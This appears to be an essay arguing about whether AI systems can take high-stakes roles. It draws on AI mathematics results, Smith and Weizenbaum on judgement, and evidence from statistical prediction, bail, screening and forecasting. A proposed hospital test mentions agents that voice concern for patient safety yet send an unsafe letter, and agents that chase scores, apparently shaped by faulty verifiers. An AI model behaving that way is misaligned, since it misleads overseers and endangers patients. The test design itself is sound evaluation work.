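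Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge set out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a toy setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Then, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts on 6 October with an argument from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November.

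The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point being counted is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 such points.

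Differentiating a polynomial can detect its repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The simpler polynomial case led Alpöge and Claude to imitate the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

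Alpöge connected ideas from different places, and Claude took the argument further than he could follow at the time. This nearly reverses the division of labour that people expected in January.

### Recombination or new ideas

Sceptics argue that all of these results recombine existing work. The zeta result combined published papers, the Navier–Stokes proof completed a human method, and the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Even the Riemann proof has a known precursor. A system trained on the published literature can try a great many combinations and use Lean to reject the failures, which is close to what Tao meant by cleverness.

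Tao also warned that company announcements are poor evidence. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom summarise a lecture in which he noted that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose costs. He added that skilled users may have steered the model, and that parts of a solution may already have been in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a test without most of these flaws. They gave five models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. Solving two open problems is a lot by any earlier standard. The scores also suggest that money alone isn't enough to solve such problems, because the other four models had the same budget.

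Tao's warning about steering applies most to the Riemann proof, because one of the few people able to direct such work was directing it. It applies least to the work on the zeta zeros, where the person in charge offered only encouragement.

Calling a result "recombination" is weaker evidence of low intelligence than it seems. In March Tao had said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take two things, one of them a new connection between unconnected areas. It would be odd to call such a connection deep before it is made and recombination afterwards. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. One of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field. He found that trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems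 that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative". Sauer's own papers reuse old tricks too, so using one somewhere unexpected is not in itself a sign of low intelligence.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also sees "clever new ideas" in the October papers. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things.

Brute force alone is a poor explanation for a proof as long as Alpöge's. A prover that got 99.9999% of its lines right but learned nothing from its mistakes would write 17 million correct lines in a row about once in 24 million attempts. Feedback from Lean makes the task far easier, but it doesn't show which true statements are worth proving along the way, and it would never supply the idea of a chain of √X theta lifts.

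If AI's advantage in mathematics lay mainly in trying many candidates, most of its results should be counterexamples. Trying candidates is an obvious way to find a counterexample, but a proof about all numbers can't come from trying numbers one by one. Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomials, and Alpöge presented the counterexample in July.

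Leech and colleagues report that most of the results in the October release are general proofs and that only 78 of the 372, or 21%, are counterexamples. Gowers had already noted in August that models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. This evidence counts against the idea that AI has mostly been finding lucky counterexamples. The results could still come from search, because a program can search for proofs too, as AlphaProof Nexus does.

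The Riemann hypothesis does not fit well with another possible explanation, that AI had solved famous problems that happened to suit it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the proof as a warning of dangerous AI, thinks this explanation no longer works as an excuse because people had named the problem in advance.

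### Proofs that nobody understands

Some critics accept that the theorems are true but think mathematics has gained little from them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, somebody who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and check the argument for themselves. Nobody can do that by reading 17 million lines of code. Most people who believe the result are trusting Lean, Alpöge and the volunteers who checked his files.

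This is a serious complaint about the Riemann proof as it stands. Alpöge published the code before he had mastered all the mathematics in it, and it is so long and rough that other mathematicians can't yet say what they will learn from it. He expects the argument to become much simpler. If it doesn't, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true without really knowing why.

The complaint works less well against the other results. Two mathematicians at Anthropic condensed the zeta proof into a short note for experts, and the October results came with papers, one of them good enough for Sauer to recognise his own trick. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is also mainly about what people get from a proof, much like Chomsky's complaint that predicting bees' behaviour doesn't explain it. It has little bearing on how intelligent the prover was. An unreadable proof may come from a system that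 understands nothing or from a capable mathematician who writes badly. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, but he still built on the work.

### Which readings of "low-level" survive

These results leave the claim that AI systems learn slowly mostly unchanged. Mathematics suits the way developers train models unusually well, because a checker can mark any number of practice problems. Alpöge learned number theory from what one person can read in a few decades, and none of these results shows a model learning the subject from so little.

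The claim that AI gets its answers by ad hoc means survives only in a weak form. The systems had no stored solutions to copy, and blind search couldn't have produced these proofs. One can still say the systems mix familiar methods, make many mistakes and need a strict checker. But so do human mathematicians, who have referees, so this is no longer much evidence of a lower kind of intelligence. Mathematicians may yet find that the Riemann proof is an enormous heap of tricks with no unifying idea, but the chain of theta lifts, which imitates Stepanov's repeated zeros, makes that less likely.

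The 2026 results count most strongly against the claim of low rank. No sensible weighting of mathematical tasks would put these systems below an ordinary adult, and most professional mathematicians would struggle to rank above them at proving theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook them in arguably the hardest mental work. Defenders of premise 3 could reply that AI is still inferior on some broader scale, but they would have to say which abilities that scale includes and why proving theorems counts for so little on it.

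For those who say these systems fall short of one human mind, the most promising reading of that claim is now that the systems have a narrow range, provided the claim is applied to work outside mathematics. Within mathematics, the October results alone covered most broad areas of the subject. Williams raises the possibility that the ability doesn't carry over much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding plans can't be formally checked the way Lean checks proofs, and making 650 failed attempts at a wedding would be impractical.

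## What judgement is, and whether calculation could amount to it

Someone planning a wedding may have to decide whether a divorced couple can share a table, and no program can mark the answer right or wrong. People usually say that such decisions take judgement, and premise 4 relies on the idea that judges, doctors and commanders need a lot of it. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist turned philosopher who died in 2025, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that calculation can't supply it. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, Smith defined judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and added that it must suit the situation and answer to it. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers excel at. His argument runs roughly as follows:

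1. Judging requires taking the world to be more than one's own representation of it.
2. Judging requires caring whether one is right.
3. Judging requires answering for what one does.
4. A system that only reckons does none of these things.
5. More data or computing power would not change that.

The conclusion is that AI built by current methods can get better and better at reckoning without ever beginning to judge.

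*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example for the first premise, which involves a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in the drive, but just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway, because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive". Smith thinks a judging mind knows that there is a real thing behind the description and "defers" to that thing, so it corrects the description when the description doesn't match the thing.

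The second premise requires that a system can tell right from wrong and that the difference matters to it. Smith took this idea from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn", a line that *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) traces back to Heidegger. "Dispassionate" therefore means impartial rather than indifferent, in the way that a good judge favours none of the parties but cares a lot about getting the case right.

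In a 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Schrier connects caring with the third premise. To be accountable for a decision, one needs some stake in how it turns out. Every living creature has such a stake, since an animal with a badly mistaken picture of its surroundings is in danger. A chess program has no stake in whether it wins, and ten times as many practice games wouldn't give it one, which is why Smith thinks scale can't help.

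Smith's "never" applies to a method, not to machines in general. His abstract refers to AI "as currently conceived", and Schrier notes that Smith didn't rule out a genuinely intelligent machine in principle.

"Machines can't judge" can also mean that they judge badly, that they can't be responsible, or that they ought not to decide. These claims are independent. A drunk surgeon is too impaired to judge well but is still responsible for the operation. A gifted child might spot the right diagnosis, but nobody would hold her responsible for a wrong one. A judge ought not to try her own brother, even if she would be fair and would take responsibility for the verdict. Test results are mainly evidence about whether machines judge badly, and they provide little guidance on who should be responsible for a decision or who should make it.

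### A patient who didn't fit the form

Smith used the word "registration" for the way a mind makes sense of the world by taking it to contain certain objects of certain kinds. He gave the example of rocks that stick up out of the sea. The number of islands depends on how much detail one includes, and the world alone doesn't determine a single correct count. Early AI programs started from a ready-made list of objects and properties. Smith thought producing such a list was one of the main achievements of intelligence, so those programs began with much of the work already done.

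In *The Power and Limits of Classification*, Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues describe a 32-year-old man who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and told the nurse that he was transgender. She found him stable and classed his case as non-urgent. Staff took blood samples, including one to test for hCG, a hormone that indicates pregnancy. Several hours later, a doctor noticed that the hCG test was positive, examined him and found that he was visibly pregnant. According to the Daily Herald, Stroumsa told reporters that the patient was "rightly classified as a man", but that the classification "threw us off from considering his actual medical needs".

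Nobody had miscalculated. "Male" was the right entry for most purposes, including how to address him. But the usual list of causes for abdominal pain differs between men and women, and only the list for women includes pregnancy. To do better, somebody had to recognize that the entry on the form didn't fully describe the patient. A triage program given only the form would have reached the wrong list faster, and training it on a million more records of male patients would probably have lowered the probability it assigned to pregnancy in a man.

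The case is also awkward for Smith, because the people in the department misregistered the patient for hours after he had told them the crucial fact. A simple program that alerted a doctor to every positive pregnancy test, whatever the form said, would have done better. Smith could fairly reply that somebody has to think of that rule first, which means imagining the patients the form leaves out. This reply works well against a program that takes in only a few boxes, but less well against a language model, which can read everything the nurse wrote down, including the patient's remark that he was transgender.

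### Mitchell on language models

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for 30 years, thinks his criticism still applies to language models. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), she writes that they are "handed the world on a silver platter" in the form of text. People have already sorted the world into nurses, wards and symptoms, and the model learns from the result.

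Mitchell illustrates what is missing with a Sesame Street story, which she found in a 2021 paper by Deb Raji and others. The monster Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Mitchell says that however much a model has trained on, there will always be things its training didn't cover, and AI can't yet deal with them reliably. Chatbots can also talk about their beliefs and desires, but she doesn't think they have any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. According to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026), Güven Güzeldere, who studies AI and consciousness, agrees that Smith's critique still applies to language models and thinks they confirm it.

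Mitchell is right about where the models' categories come from, but people also get most of their categories from others. Medical students, for example, are taught that appendicitis is a disease; they don't work it out themselves. A better test is whether a system can find new categories when the ones it inherited don't fit. GPT-6 Astra did this on a small scale in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it had to work out which shapes were objects. The games take place on a tidy grid, which is very unlike an emergency department, so Mitchell's qualification "reliably" still holds. But the result makes it much harder to maintain that a language model can register only what people have already registered for it.

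Agents also defer to the world in their behaviour. When an agent expects a program to work and the program crashes, the agent usually changes its account of the program. An agent that had noted the serial number of the right USB stick could catch the trickster. A follower of Smith could object that an error message or a serial number is only another representation. But a doctor, too, learns about a patient through test results, conversation and her own senses. If representations cut the machine off from the world, it isn't obvious why they wouldn't cut her off too.

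Philosophers have also argued that a model's words are about real things. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a phrase refers to something when it does its job by means of a mapping between the phrase and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that language models exploit such a mapping, so their sentences can be true or false. The paper objects that, even if Grindrod is right, Millikan's theory doesn't settle whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, so it gives no reason to credit the model with a mind. That objection seems correct, and it leaves Smith's point about understanding intact, but it doesn't give him a reason to expect wrong answers.

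*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims more bluntly that a model can defend a judgement only "by generating further statistically plausible text". This is no longer true where an agent can run a test or produce a proof that Lean accepts. It is closer to the truth for the seating plan, where the agent can only give more reasons, but the bride's mother has the same limitation.

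The first premise supports only a doubt about how well these systems cope when familiar categories fail, which falls short of "never". Coping poorly could be a serious weakness in a hospital, but it comes in degrees, and developers can reduce it without giving up the method.

### Caring, and what it does

Functionalists question the second premise because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. On this view, a doctor cares whether a dose is right if she checks it unprompted, puts up with some inconvenience to get it right, and changes her mind when she hears a good reason. A machine that did all this as dependably as she does would care in the only sense that affects patients.

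This view has the advantage of being testable. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose tests of a similar kind, though their subject is whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern. They describe a "functional self" as an organisation of four components that must work together to guide behaviour: treating certain states as one's own, remembering one's own past, having beliefs about oneself, and having goals and evaluations. Since a designer may simply have given an agent its goals, they suggest checking whether it keeps its commitments when no current instruction tells it to, even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and whether it revises them in response to reasons. They treat what an agent says about itself as only one kind of evidence.

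A hospital could run a simple version of this test. Suppose an agent writes discharge letters and is scored on how many it finishes in an hour. Its instructions don't mention doses, but the testers put a dose ten times too high into one record in fifty. An agent that cares about being right will stop to ask, even though this lowers its score. The testers then give a good reason for some of the odd doses, such as a rare condition that calls for a large dose, and a bad reason for others, such as the last letter having the same figure. The agent should accept the good reason and reject the bad one. An agent that has only picked up the language of caring might write that patient safety comes first and send the letter anyway. The test would also expose agents that aim for a high score instead of the right answer, a habit that training against faulty verifiers can encourage.

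*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) responds to functionalism by arguing that a machine can simulate the function of emotion, which is to narrow down the options, but lacks its substance, which is "finitude and stakes". A zebra's fear belongs to a life that can end, but the paper says an AI system has no such life and only minimises a quantity.

That may well be a real difference between zebras and machines. But the argument about high-stakes roles requires that a machine's lack of real caring make its decisions worse, and it's hard to see how it could if every effect of caring were present. People often try to keep personal stakes out of important decisions. Surgeons don't risk their own lives when they operate, and a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her has to step aside. This is consistent with Smith's view, since he wanted judges to care about the truth and not about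 their own fortunes. But then an animal's stake in its own survival is a poor model for that kind of caring.

Caring isn't enough for good judgement either. Rousse, who is sympathetic to Smith's tradition, calls care "morally neutral" and observes that drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. He thinks ethical care also requires accountability and respect for other people's autonomy. A fanatic can satisfy Smith's second premise, which is one reason Smith needed the third.

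If the functionalists are right, "never" should become "not until it passes the tests". If they are wrong, machines may lack something important that doesn't show up in their decisions. That would matter for how people should think of machines, but it is a weak reason to keep them out of a post. Either way, testers can try only a limited number of situations. People tend to assume that a conscientious nurse will still be conscientious in a flood, because they know roughly what her conscientiousness consists of, but nobody yet knows how far an agent's good behaviour in handling doses extends to situations the testers never thought of.

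### Who answers for a machine's decision

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under present law an AI system can't be responsible for anything it does, because it isn't a legal person and lacks intent or capacity. It also explains the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. A manufacturer normally answers for defects in its products, but a system that learns may act in ways the manufacturer couldn't foresee or control, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. Society then has to either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

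The usual reply is that an institution can answer for the machine. A patient harmed by a faulty scanner can sue the hospital, even though the scanner feels no remorse. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who hold this view "deflationists", because they think existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. Others would create new institutions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities that would stand for any number of AI agents. A victim could sue an A-corp in its own name and trace it to a responsible person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives more weight to the risk that responsibility will become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", and suggests finding ways to hold to account either the agent itself or somebody connected with it.

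Responsibility gaps can arise without machines. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points to the "discursive dilemma", a well-known puzzle about group decisions. Suppose three doctors are deciding whether a patient should get a transplant. To qualify, the patient must be fit for surgery and likely to keep taking the drugs afterwards.

| | Fit for surgery? | Will take the drugs? | Should get the transplant? |
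|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the doctors vote on each condition separately, the patient gets the transplant, although two of the three would have refused it. If the patient then dies, the group is responsible, but it is hard to say which doctor is. Braham and van Hees showed that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person decides for the group. Hospitals accept some unclear responsibility because they prefer to decide by committee.

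So the third premise is true of a machine on its own, but largely because of current law, which a legislature could change. It also doesn't follow that a machine inside an accountable hospital will decide badly. The premise does still set a condition for the people around the machine. To answer for a decision, the hospital should be able to explain why it made the decision and correct whatever went wrong, as well as pay compensation. A hospital that can only pay is just insuring the machine's decisions. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked how a program could give a manager enough information that "he can accept responsibility for its output" in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

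### A standard that people often miss

Smith's standard is also very high. A doctor who works through a checklist at four in the morning, too tired to think about the patient, is reckoning in much the way he describes. So is an official who refuses a claim because one box is empty. Smith accepted that judgement is an ideal people often fail to reach. If so, the fact that they are capable of it can't settle who should make a given decision.

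Suppose officials exercise real judgement in 70% of cases and get 95% of those right. In the other 30%, they are tired or indifferent and get 60% right. Overall they are right in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% of cases. A reckoning system that is right 90% of the time would be more accurate overall, though less accurate than the officials at their best. The officials could still be the safer choice if the machine's mistakes fell mostly in the gravest cases. Choosing between them requires measured comparisons of machines and experts, not just a definition of judgement.

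It is also unclear which tasks Smith's argument covers, because he gave no test for telling work that needs judgement from work that needs only reckoning. The boundary has moved before. People once admired those who could do enormous sums in their heads as geniuses, but stopped thinking of arithmetic as a high mental power once machines could do it. Where the boundary lies also depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, may regard a hard choice between two patients as a calculation with poor data. Smith would say this leaves out what matters, but he would then have to defend a view of ethics as well as a view of computers.

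Despite this objection, reckoning may never meet Smith's ideal. Even so, machines could do many jobs better than the people who now do them.

### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

Joseph Weizenbaum's objection applies even when machines perform well. At MIT in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords from what people typed and turned them into a psychotherapist's questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do, from choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes as a product of judgement. He granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some might be correct. But in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers still "ought not be given such tasks", because their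 decisions would always rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took Weizenbaum's book to mean that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer gets to know the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He also confirmed his view that there are things computers should not do, such as psychotherapy.

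McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with therapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while causing other harm. He wrote that surgeons have to treat a patient as an object while they operate, and that after many years many of them come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as objects too. A better program wouldn't remove this harm, because patients would still learn to see themselves that way from being treated by a machine.

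Benchmark results cannot refute this argument, but other evidence could. Researchers can ask patients whether they come to think less of themselves when a machine treats them, and the answer may vary by setting. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. Someone with an embarrassing illness might feel less like an object when describing it to a program than to a brisk consultant. Buchanan's more serious objection was that, taken to its extreme, this way of thinking ranks the worst human decision maker above the best possible program.

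Weizenbaum wasn't entirely consistent about "never". His remark about bases that nobody should accept rules machines out for good. But Capurro (2022), in *Joseph Weizenbaum*, quotes another sentence from the same page of the book, where Weizenbaum writes that since nobody can yet make computers wise, "we ought not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" means that the prohibition lapses if somebody builds a wise machine, and whether a machine is wise enough for a given task depends partly on how well it decides.

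The permanent prohibition is harder to argue against, because a society can keep some decisions for people whatever machines can do. Many people think a defendant is owed a verdict from someone who could imagine being locked up. That would be a respectable reason even if a program were more accurate. But keeping decisions for people also does harm, which grows as programs improve. If a program were right about asylum claims more often than officials, some of the harm from keeping the officials would fall on people they wrongly sent back.

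## Repeated decisions whose outcomes can be counted

Nobody can say how often asylum officials are wrong, because hardly anyone checks what happened to the people they sent back. In other serious work, the outcome becomes known without anyone looking for it, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a released defendant returns to court. Psychologists were comparing trained people with simple formulas on such decisions before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Their results are the oldest evidence against premise 4, the claim that high-stakes roles need a higher kind of intelligence.

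### The clinician and the formula

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In a typical study, a clinician read a patient's file and judged, for example, whether the patient would relapse. A clerk put numbers from the same file into an equation, or looked up how earlier patients with similar numbers had fared. Researchers then checked both predictions against what happened. Meehl found about 20 such studies, and the formula did at least as well as the clinician in practically all of them.

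Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He may be right about what the number means, but ignoring it leads to more mistakes. Suppose a parole board sees 100 of these delinquents and predicts that every one will reoffend. It will be right about 80 times. If it tries to pick out the 20 who won't, with no real knowledge of them as individuals, it will be right only about 68 times.

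Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 comparisons of clinicians and formulas from research on human health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%, in a later preface quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In many studies the two were about equally accurate, so clinicians were far from useless, but even then the formula has the advantage that a clerk can apply it in a minute.

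### Why a crude sum does so well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the advantage of formulas over human judges hardly depends on finding the best weight for each piece of information. The admissions committee in his department at the University of Oregon rated applicants, and years later the faculty rated the students who got in. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, though only 23 students had usable ratings from the committee. A formula with fitted weights for exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings. When Dawes put the three numbers on a common scale and simply added them, the sum reached 0.48.

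Fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the cases used to fit them, a problem equal weights avoid. According to Dawes, fitted weights outperform equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried two stranger kinds of formula. They fitted one to a particular judge's predictions, without using the real outcomes, so that it imitated the judge. The other used random weights, and they decided only whether each item should count for or against. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

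| Prediction | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

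The imitation predicted better than the judge in every row, although everything in it came from the judge. Its advantage was consistency. A person may give the same file a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Friday, whereas a formula always gives it the same score. If half the variation in a judge's ratings is noise of this kind, a policy that would have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome if applied consistently has a correlation of only 0.50 × √½, or about 0.35. The drop for the Illinois students was about the same size. Across the five rows, imitation alone closed between a fifth and nearly two thirds of the gap between the judges and equal weights.

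The random weights matched or beat the judges in all five rows. Apparently the judges' sense of how much each item mattered added little once they had picked the items and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

Adding works because the errors in different clues partly cancel out. If n clues each have a correlation r with the outcome, and an average correlation c with one another, then

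correlation of their sum with the outcome = r × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c))

The fraction under the root also gives the number of independent members that a panel is equivalent to when its members share mistakes. Three clues that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, and 0.2 with one another, are equivalent to about 2.1 independent clues, so their sum has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome.

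Dawes also describes a test in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

Nobody would call that ratio intelligent, since it learns nothing and answers only one question. The formulas are therefore easily low-level enough for premise 3. Yet they did part of a professional's work better than most of the professionals did, which is hard to reconcile with premise 4.

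People still did an important part of the work, though. Dawes thought experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the features they had recorded did predict survival. This may give some support to Brian Cantwell Smith's view, since the doctors looked at the tissue and found the features in it, which no machine could have done in the 1970s.

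### Jail or release before trial

Bail decisions, unlike most of Dawes's examples, affect someone's freedom. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm to make this prediction from New York City records.

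The algorithm was hard to compare with the judges because, when it would have released a defendant whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what that defendant would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that out of 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and picks ten of them to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

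In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they are less reliable than the direct comparison, but they are large enough that considerable error would still leave an improvement.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These results matter because judges could also be pursuing aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violence in particular or treating racial groups fairly. A later, more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported by Courthouse News, is that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

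A formula is not necessarily accurate. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables, for over a million defendants. *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Before a program replaces judges' predictions, it needs to be tested against those judges.

### Mammograms in Sweden

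Modern systems can also do some of the looking that Dawes left to experts. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

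Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The two percentages make the benefit to patients look more certain than it is. They are shares of all the cancers that were found at screening or came to light in the next two years. They imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without it. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer diagnosed later. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden for more than two years, and some might never have done harm. However, the better detection rate held for invasive cancers, which can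 spread.

The trial shows that a second trained reader was often unnecessary, but not how well the AI would do alone, because a radiologist read every scan in both groups. Reading scans is a large part of a radiologist's work, and if it requires the higher kind of intelligence, the AI let the hospitals do it with much less of that intelligence.

### Forecasting events that happen once

A bail algorithm can learn from thousands of earlier defendants, but a particular election or ceasefire has no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters have to decide for themselves which facts matter, a job Dawes assigned to people. Superforecasters, the best human forecasters, earned that name through their records in forecasting tournaments.

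The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that in the autumn of 2025, superforecasters led the best language models on the institute's ForecastBench test by 0.017, or about a year of progress.

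By July 2026, superforecasters' lead over AI systems had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, many of which concern one-off events. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

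Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute was comparing new machines with an old human score. This is a serious weakness, which the institute lists among its own caveats. Dominus (2026) also points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and that none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. Matching the superforecasters may therefore mean little more than staying close to the price. AI forecasts can still contain information the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the market, but combining the two did better than the market alone.

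Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professional forecasters and bots compete in the same season, so its comparison doesn't depend on the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing by 12 points.

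In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He also works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. He thinks it's still unclear how well this carries over to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

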